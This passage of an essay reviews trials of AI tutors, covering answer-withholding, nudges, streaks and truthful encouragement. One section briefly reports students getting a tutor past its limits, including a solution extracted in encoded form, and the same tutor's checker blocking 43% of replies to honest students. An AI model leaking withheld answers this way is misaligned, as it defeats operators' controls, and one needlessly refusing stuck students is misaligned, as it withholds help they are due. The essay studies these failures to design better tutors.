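Signs of the same harm appear outside the trial. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12. Those who adopted AI also finished their homework 30% faster. *Beyond Access* (2026) compares guided, unrestricted and no chatbot use in an undergraduate statistics course. The guided students scored about 14 points higher on the final exam than the unrestricted ones, but the 95% interval runs from −1 to +29, so there may be no real difference. The guided students had shown no consistent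 advantage during assisted practice, so anyone judging the chatbots by practice scores would have missed any real difference.

Asher and colleagues' trial is a more direct comparison of withholding the answer and explaining it. In one exchange, a participant had to write an equation for a dog yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and left out a whole side. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and later whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. On questions close to the practice problems, people with this tutor scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the two groups that read explanations, a difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). They did no better on the other two questions, one of which combined several skills. Their practice also took longer, 13 minutes against about 7 for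 the others. The test came right after the session, so the trial doesn't show what they remembered a week later.

FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* describes a Tennessee experiment in which more than 6,000 middle school students practiced fractions for 50 minutes and took a test a week later. After a mistake during practice, some could read a worked solution, while others had an AI tutor walk them through the steps. Half of each group also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Students with both the AI tutor and this rule scored about 3 percentage points higher than students with conventional software, mainly because they did better on the easiest questions. Philip Oreopoulos, the economist who led the study, said it gave "some hints" that AI has positive value.

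### Trials without exercises to give away

Open access to a chatbot can also help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary ChatGPT without restrictions. On a test without AI, the students with access scored 0.25 SD higher, and a week later they were still 0.27 SD ahead. They mostly used ChatGPT to explain difficult ideas, and only 16% used it to draft answers.

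Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, expected that briefly withholding an AI tutor would help students. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes with an economics textbook. One group had the tutor throughout, one had to read alone for the first 10 minutes, and one had no tutor. The group with the tutor throughout outperformed the textbook-only group by 0.34 SD, but the group that had to wait did not clearly outperform the textbook-only group. Contrary to the prediction, students who had the tutor throughout did better than those who had to wait, by 0.21 SD, though this difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait sent a burst of long prompts as soon as the tutor became available, while those who had it throughout used it as they read.

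In both experiments, students were trying to understand a text, not solve exercises that the AI could answer for them. Lena is in the same position when she asks her tutor what factoring *is*, and withholding the explanation would probably just slow her down. The case for withholding applies only when a student asks for an answer that the exercise requires them to work out.

### Trials in which few students used the tutor

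The University of Maryland wanted to test its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 of its students, according to *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the trial, which involved 30 instructors and 2,379 students in the fall of 2025. Half of the instructors were randomly chosen to have their classes receive the assistant. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation in online course activities by 0.90 SD. Across all the courses, the estimated loss in grades was 0.29 SD, but this estimate was less certain. First-generation students appeared to lose more than twice as much as others.

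Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, noticed that only about 15% of the students with access to the assistant ever opened it, and around 40% of those did so for a single session. If using the assistant caused the whole drop, each student who opened it would have had to lose roughly two and a half standard deviations, enough to take an average student into the bottom 1%. That isn't believable, so either having the assistant available changed how instructors and students behaved, whether or not they used it, or the two sets of classes differed in some other way.

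The trial provides even less evidence about withholding answers. The assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students instead at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues write that their findings don't establish what a more scaffolded tutor would do.

Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo, withholds answers, but students seldom used it when they made mistakes. In a two-year randomized trial in 18 middle schools, summarized by Asher and colleagues, students turned to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what Khan Academy's practice exercises achieve without generative AI. Human tutoring for struggling students averages 0.32 SD. Students can easily ignore a tutor that stays in a corner of the screen until asked and then answers with a question. In Asher's experiment and in Tennessee,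 the tutor stepped in after each mistake, whether or not the learner had asked for help.

### Separating withholding from everything else

The LearnLM trial in UK schools randomly gave pupils who had made a mistake a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM under a human's supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that pupils then got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The gap between LearnLM and the human tutors could be chance, because its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. Conversation seems to have helped more than prewritten hints, but the trial had no group whose tutor told pupils the answer, so it can't show what withholding the answer contributed.

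Most of the other trials have the same gap, or they change several things at once.

| Trial | Who could get the answer | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT Base users, but not GPT Tutor users | Teachers had designed GPT Tutor's hints |
| Asher and colleagues | Everyone in the end, but the questioned group had to try again first | Smaller steps, encouragement, twice the time |
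| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | No group had a tutor that handed it over | Conversation against fixed hints |
| Contractor and Reyes | Everyone with ChatGPT | The comparison group had no AI |
| Fischer and colleagues | Both tutored groups, one after a wait | Ten minutes less with the tutor |
| Gallegos | Everyone | Advice on how to study |
| Liu and colleagues | Students in nearly all the classes with the assistant | The comparison group had no assistant |

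Bastani's practice scores suggest that GPT Tutor did more than withhold answers. If it had only withheld the answers that GPT Base gave, its users should have done worse in practice than GPT Base's users, but they did far better. The hints may be part of the reason. Contractor and Reyes point out that these came from teachers. Plain GPT-4 had no such help and made many mistakes in mathematics.

A cleaner test would compare two settings of the same tutor. Pisan proposed this in August 2026 as the next step for his own system. Some students would have no tutor, some would have the current tutor, and some would have the same tutor with permission to explain solutions in full. All would take a test without the tool two weeks after the unit. He hasn't run the study, and nobody else seems to have either. In October, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Do LLM Tutors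 Actually Teach?* and found that evidence is thin on whether people learn, remember later, and can use what they learned on new problems, which are the outcomes that matter for this argument.

From all this, I think a tutor that makes Lena try, helps her through the step and lets her finish will probably teach her more than a chatbot that does her homework. It is unknown how much of that benefit comes from refusing to give the answer. The retries and smaller steps may produce most of it, and the tutor may have to withhold the answer only because she would otherwise skip them.

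### Getting a chatbot to hold back

By default, chatbots explain everything at once. *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) tested models on 10,512 questions that children had asked on a science platform. Every model, large or small, gave away the key scientific terms in its first reply more than 96% of the time. To correct this, the paper trained a small model on examples of Socratic tutoring and then rewarded it for controlling what it disclosed. Treating every key term as a giveaway is stricter than good teaching requires, though. A child can work out that sunlight bounces off the air, but questions alone won't teach her the word "scattering" if she has never heard it.

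A company can also tell a model to withhold the answer, and the model will often comply until a student pushes. When Pisan first tested his tutor against scripted students who demanded answers, it stayed within its permitted level of help about 77% of the time. It gave out fragments of code, and after he stopped that, it described the exact bug in plain English, which gives away just as much. In real logs, someone had persuaded a model to provide a solution in encoded form. Pisan's system therefore enforces the limit outside the chatbot, with a filter that removes solution code and another model that checks risky replies before the student sees them.

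His tutor also erred in the opposite direction. In the first test, the checking model sent back 43% of its replies to honest students who were stuck. One cause was a rule that gave capable students less help, which left those with a bug without a useful hint. After several rounds of fixes, the tutor stayed within its limits every time, and none of its replies to honest students needed revising. However, the test used only about two dozen scripted messages, which were less inventive than what real students write.

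A tutor can follow its rule perfectly and still be tiresome. In the LearnLM trial, human supervisors changed about a quarter of the model's drafts, and 44% of those changes adjusted the pace, mostly to keep pupils from getting exasperated. One supervisor described the model digging deeper into why an answer was right when the child, who already had the answer, just wanted to move on.

### What students want, and what they can switch off

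*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 Chinese secondary school students about what an AI tutor should do when they are stuck on a mathematics problem. Two-thirds chose hints that let them keep thinking, and only 3% chose the correct answer. In their own words, more than half said that a tutor should never give the answer directly. About half wanted small hints first and stronger help if those failed.

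The students in the survey were recruited through their teachers and had no homework at stake when they answered. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) examines how students used a programming assistant that gave guided help but also had a "See Solution" button. Half of the 885 students pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. This contradicts the survey less than it seems to, because half the students never used the button, and someone can prefer hints in general but still sometimes want the solution.

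Students with no such button rarely ask outright for the answer. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 142,526 messages from 309 cybersecurity students to a Socratic tutor and found that only 3.5% were direct requests for a solution. These requests appeared in about 26% of conversations in which the student kept pasting in code and errors, but in only 12% of those in which the student steered with specific questions. The overall figure may be low partly because the designers hadn't given the tutor the solutions, and students learned that they couldn't get them by asking.

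OpenAI's study mode, Google's Guided Learning and Anthropic's learning mode all came out in 2025 as options that users could leave for ordinary chat. On a personal account, then, these modes withhold answers only from people who are willing, at that moment, to do without them. This satisfies the override premise about as fully as possible, but the modes therefore do little for the students who most need them. Schools and universities can choose differently, as at Maryland, where the instructor picked the mode.

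A tutor can withhold the answer at first and give it later. The tutor in Asher's experiment stated the correct equation if the participant hadn't found it after six replies. A rule like this gives Lena a reason to try, guarantees that she will eventually get the answer, and delays her by a few minutes at most. It seems a better default than letting her reveal the answer immediately or refusing to give it indefinitely.

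### Teaching, paternalism and deception

Whether the hint is right for Lena depends on details the tutor can often learn by asking. If she is practicing for Friday's test and has factored equations before, withholding the answer is ordinary teaching. If she has already written down 2 and 3 and wants to know whether they are right, she has done the work and needs feedback, so the tutor should confirm her answer or show her how to check it by putting each number back into the equation.

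Suppose a student has to solve a quadratic equation in her physics homework, where x is the time at which a ball passes a certain height. She has shown many times that she can factor, and tonight she is trying to understand motion. A tutor that makes her factor the equation herself is getting in her way, whatever teaching theory it is following, because nobody's goal at the moment is for her to practice factoring.

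Refusing to give Ruth the answer was paternalistic, and it can be with a willing learner too. An adult who wants to learn can still reasonably decline to spend twice the time for 9 more points on one kind of question, as in Asher's experiment, because the time is hers. A tutor she can't override takes that decision from her, even if it is right that she would learn more. The school may set the terms for Lena because of her age and her later independence, so a locked setting is easier to defend. It still has to come with help she can use. If she can't follow the hint, she won't learn to solve the problem and will probably get the answer from another chatbot.

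The hint is legitimate largely because Lena can see what the tutor is doing. When the tutor says "I'm not going to give you the answer yet," she knows that it has the answer and is withholding it, so she knows what she could object to. If it falsely says "I don't know the answer," she can't argue with the refusal or look for an override, because she doesn't know that anything is being withheld. She also gets a false belief about how far she can rely on the tutor for mathematics. "I can't give you the answer" is true if her school has locked the setting. If she could change the setting herself, the statement is misleading, and the tutor should tell her where the switch is.

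Leaving the solution out of a tutor's instructions can make some denials true. The designers of the cybersecurity tutor did this, so the tutor could honestly have said that nobody had given it the solution. But a tutor helping a learner with x² − 5x + 6 = 0 still couldn't truthfully say that it can't work out the answer, because any current model can solve the equation quickly.

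## Nudges, rewards and pressure to keep a learner working

Hints help Lena only while she is working, and by nine in the evening she may want to stop. Her tutor can affect how long she continues without saying anything about quadratics. In rough order of increasing pressure, it can choose her next problem, remind her of a deadline, compare her with her classmates, count her points or streak, or make her feel guilty or afraid.

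Estimates of how well nudges work vary widely. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 papers on nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then corrected the same data for journals' preference for successful experiments, and the average fell to 0.04. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) cites this correction as a reason to doubt that reframing a choice moves people as easily as popular books suggest. The average effect is also a poor guide to any one method. Mette Trier Damgaard and Helena Skyt Nielsen's 2018 review, *Nudging in Education*, found that nudges are cheap and often help, but that few help everyone and some do harm.

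### Task order and defaults

People tend to keep the default option because changing it takes effort and they may assume that whoever set it had a good reason. In 2020 Peter Bergman and colleagues reported a trial in which schools offered about 7,000 parents text alerts about their children's schoolwork. Fewer than 1% signed up when they had to do so on a website. When the schools enrolled parents automatically and let them opt out, 95% stayed enrolled, and their children's grades rose slightly.

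The next problem a tutor offers is also a default if Lena can skip it. Its difficulty matters because learners get bored with problems that are too easy and give up on problems that are too hard. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of setting difficulty in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until they had made an effort. Half, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

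The algorithm used a simple model of learning:

E′ = c + (E − c) × e^(−s(1.2 + d))

Here E is the number of serious attempts a student would currently need on a standard problem, and E′ is the number after one more problem. c is the lowest number she could reach with practice, s is her learning speed, and d is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 to 3. Suppose she needs 5 attempts, could get down to 2, and has a learning speed of 0.2. She would need about 4.4 attempts after the easiest problem and about 3.3 after the hardest.

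In this model, students always learn the most from the hardest problem, so an algorithm designed only for fast progress would assign only the hardest problems. Chung and colleagues wanted to keep students engaged, so they gave the algorithm one point for matching a student's estimated level, minus a quarter of a point for each level it was off. To choose each problem, the algorithm simulated the next ten problems many times and picked the difficulty with the best expected score. Afterward, a language model counted the student's serious attempts, ignoring changes such as added spaces, and the system updated its estimate of her. The system also used the quality of her earlier chats to predict how quickly she would learn.

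On a written exam without devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. These figures cover 770 students and exclude 154 seniors, who had the algorithm for only about half their course. Including the seniors reduces the gain to about 0.11 SD, which is no longer statistically clear. The paper equates 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, but in The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026), Chung concedes that the conversion is "not a perfect estimate".

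Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent about an hour on each module, roughly twice as long as the other group. The algorithm may have helped mainly by getting students to work longer on each problem. The students had consented to the study, but the researchers didn't tell them the details of the random assignment. A student who got a hard problem probably couldn't tell whether it came from a fixed list or from an algorithm that had analyzed her code and her chats.

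The trial shows a problem with defining manipulation simply as hidden influence. The algorithm's choices were hidden, but hardly anyone would say it manipulated students by giving them problems they could just about solve.

### Reminders

Reminders work by drawing a student's attention to work she may fully intend to hand in but lose track of, especially in an online course where she never sees her classmates. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial with 2,483 students in two large online courses at Georgia State University, one in American government and one in microeconomics. Half of the students got two or three texts a week from a chatbot about deadlines, missing work and tutoring, with wording that depended on whether they were up to date. They could text back questions, which the software matched to prewritten answers or passed to a teaching assistant.

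Students who got the texts were 4 percentage points more likely to earn an A or a B, up from 61%. However, this wasn't one of the main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, which included the numerical final grade and the share of students who failed, got a D or withdrew. Neither of those changed clearly across the two courses combined. In microeconomics, women's final grades rose by 7 points, while men's didn't rise. All the students were already getting email reminders from their instructors, so the trial measures only what the texts added.

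The texts don't seem to have annoyed many people. Only 3 to 4% opted out, although everyone in the trial had already agreed to receive texts from the university. The texts did not improve students' grades in their other courses that term, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that students followed the specific advice without developing habits they could use elsewhere.

Other trials had mixed results. Emails that appeared to come from an instructor led students to do more practice problems but didn't raise their grades. When professors sent students emails about their individual standing in the course, students from underrepresented minorities got better grades and were more likely to graduate. Who sends a message and how well it fits the student may matter more than the reminder itself.

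The account of manipulation as pressure is hard to apply to reminders, because a reminder and a nag can use the same words. The first time an AI tutor tells Lena "your problem set is due tomorrow," she may have forgotten. By the fifth time she already knows, and the message works, if at all, by making it more tiresome to refuse than to comply. On this account, we can correctly say that the pressure has increased, but not when the reminders became manipulative. It seems more useful to ask whether Lena could still have forgotten the deadline.

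### Comparison with classmates

News about other people can show Lena what is possible for someone like her. It can also make her want to keep up or feel ashamed. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry from an app that advertises the most popular dishes nearby. He chooses out of worry about missing out, although popularity isn't one of the criteria he would use if he took time to think.

Telling students how they compare with their peers has helped in some schools and done harm in others. Ghazala Azmat and Nagore Iriberri (2010) studied a Spanish high school that told students for one year how their grades compared with the class average, and grades rose by 5%. When Azmat and other colleagues later told university students their rank, the students passed fewer exams for a while. Many had thought they ranked lower than they did, so learning their actual rank may have led them to relax.

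Leonardo Bursztyn and Robert Jensen (2015) report a larger effect in computer-based remedial courses at American high schools. Performance fell by 24% after the software began to display a leaderboard of the top students. The decline was steepest among those who had been doing best. Bursztyn and Jensen concluded that students were trying to stay off the board, apparently because it was embarrassing to look hard-working in these classrooms.

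All these comparisons were true, which makes them hard for the trickery account to classify. Whether a true remark misdirects a student depends on what she was wondering, and Lena's tutor rarely knows whether she doubts that the problem can be solved or already feels slow.

### Points and streaks

Points reward a learner immediately for work whose benefits may take years to appear. Streaks also draw on people's dislike of losing something they already have. Michael Sailer and Lisa Homner (2020) pooled experiments on *gamification*, the use of game elements outside games, and found average gains of 0.49 SD in learning and 0.36 SD in motivation. Most of the experiments tested several elements at once, so these averages don't show the effect of streaks alone.

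Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch (2023) studied streaks in seven experiments. People were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an intact streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same things. Participants treated keeping the streak as a goal in its own right. A streak may therefore help Lena on day 41 but discourage her the day after she misses a day.

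According to Noggle's Mistake Account, a late-night streak warning manipulates Lena if she practices against her better judgment. The verdict is less clear if she has come to care about the streak count for its own sake and would still stay up for it after thinking it over. She then makes no obvious mistake, but she has this goal only because the app displays a number.

#### Rewards and existing interest

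Another worry is that rewards replace interest. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett took preschoolers who liked drawing and promised some of them a certificate for doing it. A week or two later, with no reward on offer, those children spent about half as much time drawing as children who had been promised nothing. Children who got the certificate as a surprise drew as much as before.

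Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments on rewards and motivation in 1999. Expected rewards for doing or finishing a task reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, while praise increased it by about 0.3. They attribute the reduction to people coming to see the reward as their reason for doing the task and feeling less in control of it.

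Judy Cameron and W. David Pierce, the best-known critics, think this conclusion is too general. Their 2001 review with Katherine Banko found that rewards reduced interest mainly when people already liked the task and the reward didn't depend on doing it well. On dull tasks, rewards increased later interest. Deci and his colleagues also held that a boring task leaves little interest to undermine, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The effect of a tutor's rewards therefore depends largely on whether Lena likes algebra. Counting her days could weaken her interest if she does, while points might get her far enough to find something she likes if she doesn't.

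Most of this research used money, prizes or certificates, and points may have weaker effects, both good and bad. In a 2017 experiment by Elisa Mekler and colleagues, points, levels and leaderboards led people to write more tags for the same set of images but did not change how much they enjoyed the task.

#### Kahoot!

Inon applies his three criteria to Kahoot!, a quiz game that many teachers use. The teacher puts multiple-choice questions on a shared screen, and pupils answer on their own devices. Faster correct answers earn more points, and a leaderboard appears after each question.

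Considering the game's consequences, Inon finds good evidence that most pupils enjoy it, and in one study the enjoyment lasted through five months of regular use. He finds some evidence that it helps with vocabulary, but the evidence for wider learning is thin because most researchers asked students whether they had learned instead of testing them. Some pupils dislike the game, and one complained that the same students won every time. He has also seen pupils cheat, for example by playing on two devices under different names.

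Inon's objections about understanding are more original. Kahoot! has no "I don't know" button, so guessing is always better than admitting ignorance, and a pupil who thinks fast beats one who thinks carefully. Inon worries that children who play for years in many subjects will come to believe that being quick means being clever, partly because the idea is already common outside the game. Pupils and teachers may also overlook that the game serves a company. He quotes a co-founder as saying, "We as a company are not interested in what they are teaching".

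On trust, Inon compares a teacher who uses Kahoot! uncritically to one who hands out free sweets from a manufacturer. But he doesn't think gamification is always exploitative, and he thinks most classroom games are fine. In one he likes, each pupil writes a story for a minute and passes it on. The time limit makes the exercise exciting, pupils practice the skill it is meant to teach, and the teacher can change the rules. If teachers use Kahoot!, he wants them to discuss with pupils the assumptions behind it and who profits from it.

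A streak does badly by these standards. It rewards Lena for turning up daily, whether or not she learns anything, so one easy problem before midnight counts as much as an hour on factoring. She also can't change the rule.

### Guilt and fear

Guilt makes people want to make amends and fear makes them want to escape danger, so a tutor that produces either feeling can offer more practice as a way to relieve it. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments on frightening messages, mostly about health, and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The messages worked better when they also assured people that they could follow the recommendation.

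David Putwain and Richard Remedios (2014) asked English pupils how often their mathematics teachers warned them about the consequences of failing. Pupils who felt more threatened by the warnings were less motivated and later got lower exam marks. This doesn't prove that the warnings did harm, since struggling pupils have more reason to feel threatened, but they are also the pupils a tutor would be most likely to try to frighten.

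Open guilt trips, like the one Mike used on his daughter Janice, are a problem for the account of manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what she prefers to do is seriously immoral, but skipping a problem set isn't seriously immoral. If Lena had promised a friend she would do her half of a joint project, some guilt would be appropriate, and her tutor could reasonably mention the friend. Similarly, "the test is on Friday and you haven't solved one of these alone yet" may worry her, but the worry fits the facts and she can act on it.

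### Whether the tutor's choices are unavoidable

Defenders of nudges reply to many of these worries that some framing is inevitable. This reply isn't enough, because passengers on a crowded subway inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't justify one of them shoving his rival out of the door.

Koralus disputes Sunstein's claim that people inevitably choose within some "choice architecture", meaning the way their options are arranged. He argues that for many choices, a wide range of arrangements gives about the same result, and that experience weakens some framing effects. He also thinks Sunstein stretches the term by applying it to things like a sunny day or a romantic moon. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew without a planner, so the existence of layouts doesn't make planning inevitable.

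Neither reply shows that deliberate steering is wrong. Lena's tutor has to give her some next problem, and picking one at random to avoid influencing her would make it a worse tutor. The man on the subway wrongs his rival because he uses the crowd as cover for a purpose of his own that harms the rival, whereas a tutor that chooses a problem to show Lena how factoring works is doing its job.

The defense that steering is unavoidable applies to fewer tactics as the pressure on the learner rises. A tutor can easily avoid mentioning classmates, and its designers can choose not to count streaks.

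### Boosts

A tutor can also make itself less necessary by teaching learners to plan their study. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, distinguish nudges, which steer people's behavior, from *boosts*, which build their ability to decide for themselves. A tutor that texts Lena at seven every evening is nudging her. It could give her a boost instead by showing her how to look over the week on Sunday and choose her own study times.

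*Nudging and Boosting* lists seven differences between nudges and boosts, including how reversible their effects are. Lena will probably start forgetting again if the texts stop, but a skill can remain after the tutoring ends. The Georgia State result looks like a nudge's effect in this respect, since it didn't carry over to other courses. Boosts also need the learner's cooperation, which makes them hard to use in secret.

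In a small trial by Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2011), high school students spent half an hour naming what might stop them from preparing for a test and planning what they would do about it. They later completed over 60% more practice questions than a comparison group. Larger trials have been disappointing. René Kizilcec and colleagues (2020) tried planning exercises and similar methods with about a quarter of a million people in online courses. Making plans increased activity for the first few weeks but didn't help people finish.

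Boosting therefore won't always replace nudging. Hertwig says in *Boosting good decisions* that the two can complement each other, and that competence protects people against "commercial nudging". A tutor could combine them by asking Lena when she wants reminders and using those reminders as scaffolding, sending fewer as she starts work without them. A company that profits from frequent visits has some reason not to do this.

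### Koralus's case against nudging by AI

Koralus thinks that nudging becomes a different kind of problem when an AI does it for millions of people. Governments have used nudges on a limited set of decisions, such as pensions and organ donation, while an AI assistant could influence almost anything its user decides. He gives several reasons why this would erode autonomy, by which he means owning one's judgments:

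- If everyone gets different nudges, people have no shared experience to discuss and can't easily hold anyone to account.
- The nudges depend on somebody's model of how the world works. People who always choose through that model get fewer chances to find out where it is wrong.
- People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so constant help can shape the standards by which they later judge the help.

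Koralus's alternative is an AI that works like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure students consider the important questions and lets them answer differently, without trying to win them over to its own view. Koralus counts a judgment as someone's own if it would survive a suitable range of questions. Choosing a dish because everyone else is ordering it fails this test, but a habit of ordering fish may pass even if the person has never thought about it. A question can change Lena's mind and still leave the judgment her own, because she changes it for reasons she accepts.

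The argument has some force in tutoring. The Taipei students did better when an algorithm chose the difficulty, but nobody tested whether they got better at choosing their own practice. A student whose tutor has always chosen her practice may not know what to work on when she gets to university. If 30 pupils each get a different sequence of problems, neither they nor their teacher can easily notice when the tutor stops giving some of them hard ones.

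Koralus's alternative, having the AI ask questions, is less convincing. Choosing the questions also steers the learner, and Koralus accepts that a question can be manipulative. He therefore requires the AI to aim at the truth, but a learner can't easily check whether it does. Lena also isn't free to reach a different conclusion about a quadratic equation, as a philosophy student can be about a philosophical question. The tutor's questions lead her to the correct solutions, 2 and 3, as they should.

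Questions also do little for someone who is tired. If Lena wants to stop at nine, questions about why she is studying could be as wearing as nagging. Koralus doubts that people would buy an agent that shows them warnings they dislike. But people do pay for trainers who push them, and Daniel, the bookkeeping student, asked his tutor to drill him. When someone has asked for a nudge and can cancel it, the decision still seems to be their own. The accountability problem remains, but an outside examiner could reduce it by checking which problems the tutor gives to which learners.

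Koralus's objection is strongest against steering that someone else set up, that the learner can't see, and that covers most of what she does. It applies less to a reminder she scheduled herself, which has none of these features.

### The silent switch, the classmates and the streak

The tutor may switch Lena to an easier problem if the new one isolates what she is stuck on and the tutor brings her back to the original. The Taipei trial supports adjusting difficulty for beginners, but not making everything easier, since the adaptive group got harder problems on average. The tutor doesn't have to explain a single switch, because explaining every choice would be tedious, but it should answer honestly if she asks. Usually it can just say, "Let's try one with smaller numbers first." Researchers can test whether a nudge still works after such an explanation. If the tutor keeps her on easier material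 for weeks, she and her teacher need to know, because that affects what she will be able to do later.

The tutor should drop the remark that most of Lena's classmates have finished. It may not make her work harder, and she may conclude that she is slow. But if she says the problem is impossible, the tutor could tell her that most of the class solved it with Tuesday's method, which also gives her something to try.

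The streak warning is the hardest of the three to defend. The tutor could do without it, it draws Lena's attention to a number that measures attendance, and it works best when she has the most to lose. A streak is acceptable if Lena turns it on herself, can pause it without penalty, and decides what counts as a day's work. Even then, the tutor shouldn't use it to keep her up at 11 at night. It could instead tell her which problem to start with tomorrow.

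## Encouragement, pretence and leading questions: how truthful a tutor must be

After her third wrong answer, Lena types, "I'm just bad at this." Her tutor can keep her going in several ways that are not quite truthful. It can say it is sure she will succeed, call her attempt excellent, or pretend to be stuck too. It can make a deliberate mistake for her to catch. It can also teach her a rule that she will learn is false in a later course, or ask questions that sound open when it will accept only one answer.

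Whether any of these deceives Lena depends on what she thinks the tutor is doing. An actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is watching a play. If Lena and her tutor agree that it will play a confused pupil, she isn't misled about what it knows. Agreement can also excuse a deception that still happens. If the tutor warns her in September that some of its solutions will contain mistakes, she may still briefly believe a wrong line in October, but she accepted that risk.

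### Confidence without grounds

"I'm sure you can do this" is partly a claim about what the tutor expects. Inon compares saying it insincerely to saying "I do not see a tree" while looking at what you take to be a tree, which is an attempt to deceive even if the tree turns out to be a realistic model. A teacher who expects a pupil to fail but says she expects him to pass deceives him about her expectations, even if he passes. So does a teacher who has no expectation, such as one who tells a pupil she met that morning that he has unfulfilled potential. But a teacher who thinks that only a pupil's low opinion of himself is holding him back can sincerely tell him he is capable of more.

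Some advice to teachers recommends faking high expectations, based on a famous experiment. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson told elementary school teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make unusual intellectual gains. The researchers had actually picked the pupils at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8, with most of the difference in first and second grade. Rosenthal and Jacobson called this the Pygmalion effect.

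Researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since. Robert Thorndike objected in 1968 that the IQ test gave unreliable scores for such young children. Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 experiments in 1984 and found that the effect almost disappeared when teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before hearing the false information. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber's 2005 review, which Inon quotes, concluded that such effects are real but typically small, and may fade more often than they build up. The effects may be powerful for pupils from stigmatized groups, but in general teachers' expectations may predict results mostly because the expectations are accurate.

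None of this directly tests the advice to teachers. As Inon points out, the researchers deceived the teachers, who then sincerely expected more of certain pupils. A teacher who follows the advice has to pretend, and Inon cites Bella DePaulo's conclusion that teachers who fake high expectations are slightly but noticeably less convincing than those who have them. An AI tutor that only types has no face or voice to reveal the pretence, but pupils can compare screens and will soon notice if it expresses the same confidence in everyone.

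Inon then applies his three criteria. Suppose a pupil believes her teacher's false confidence and fails the exam. She may decide that the teacher is a poor judge and ignore the next compliment, or she may go on trusting the teacher and blame herself. She might have studied less because the teacher seemed to think she was ready. False confidence also tends to end the conversation, whereas telling a pupil "I don't think you're ready" leads naturally to the question of what is missing.

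He still thinks false encouragement is sometimes right, because teachers owe pupils goodwill as well as truthfulness, and a fragile pupil who barely knows her teacher may take an honest forecast as a sign of dislike. But he concludes that a general policy of communicating false expectations would breach pupils' trust. A company that instructs its tutor to always express confidence in the student has adopted such a policy.

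Inon's hard cases also seem easier if the teacher doesn't have to predict how the learner will do. She can say, "Let's see how far you get with the first step," which is kind and truthful.

Spectators at a marathon shout "You can do it!" at strangers, and runners don't take this as an assessment of their ability. If Lena and her tutor both understood "I'm sure" as this kind of encouragement, it wouldn't deceive her, but it also couldn't give her any reason to think she can factor.

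### Praise

Praise can mislead a learner about the quality of her work, and even when she believes it, it can lead her to avoid harder tasks. Eddie Brummelman and colleagues (2014) had 240 children at a science museum copy a van Gogh painting. Each child then got a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful," or gave no praise. The children then chose between easy and difficult pictures to copy. After inflated praise, those with low self-esteem chose easier pictures than they did after plain praise, perhaps because they felt they now had a standard to keep up, while those with high self-esteem chose harder ones. The same paper found that adults were more inclined to give inflated praise to children with low self-esteem.

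Whether a tutor praises ability or effort may matter too. In 1998 Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck had fifth graders solve a set of problems, then praised them either for being smart or for working hard. After a harder set on which everyone did badly, those praised for being smart gave up sooner and did worse. Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) tried to reproduce this with Chinese pupils and mostly could not, so a tutor's designers shouldn't expect much from having it praise effort instead of intelligence.

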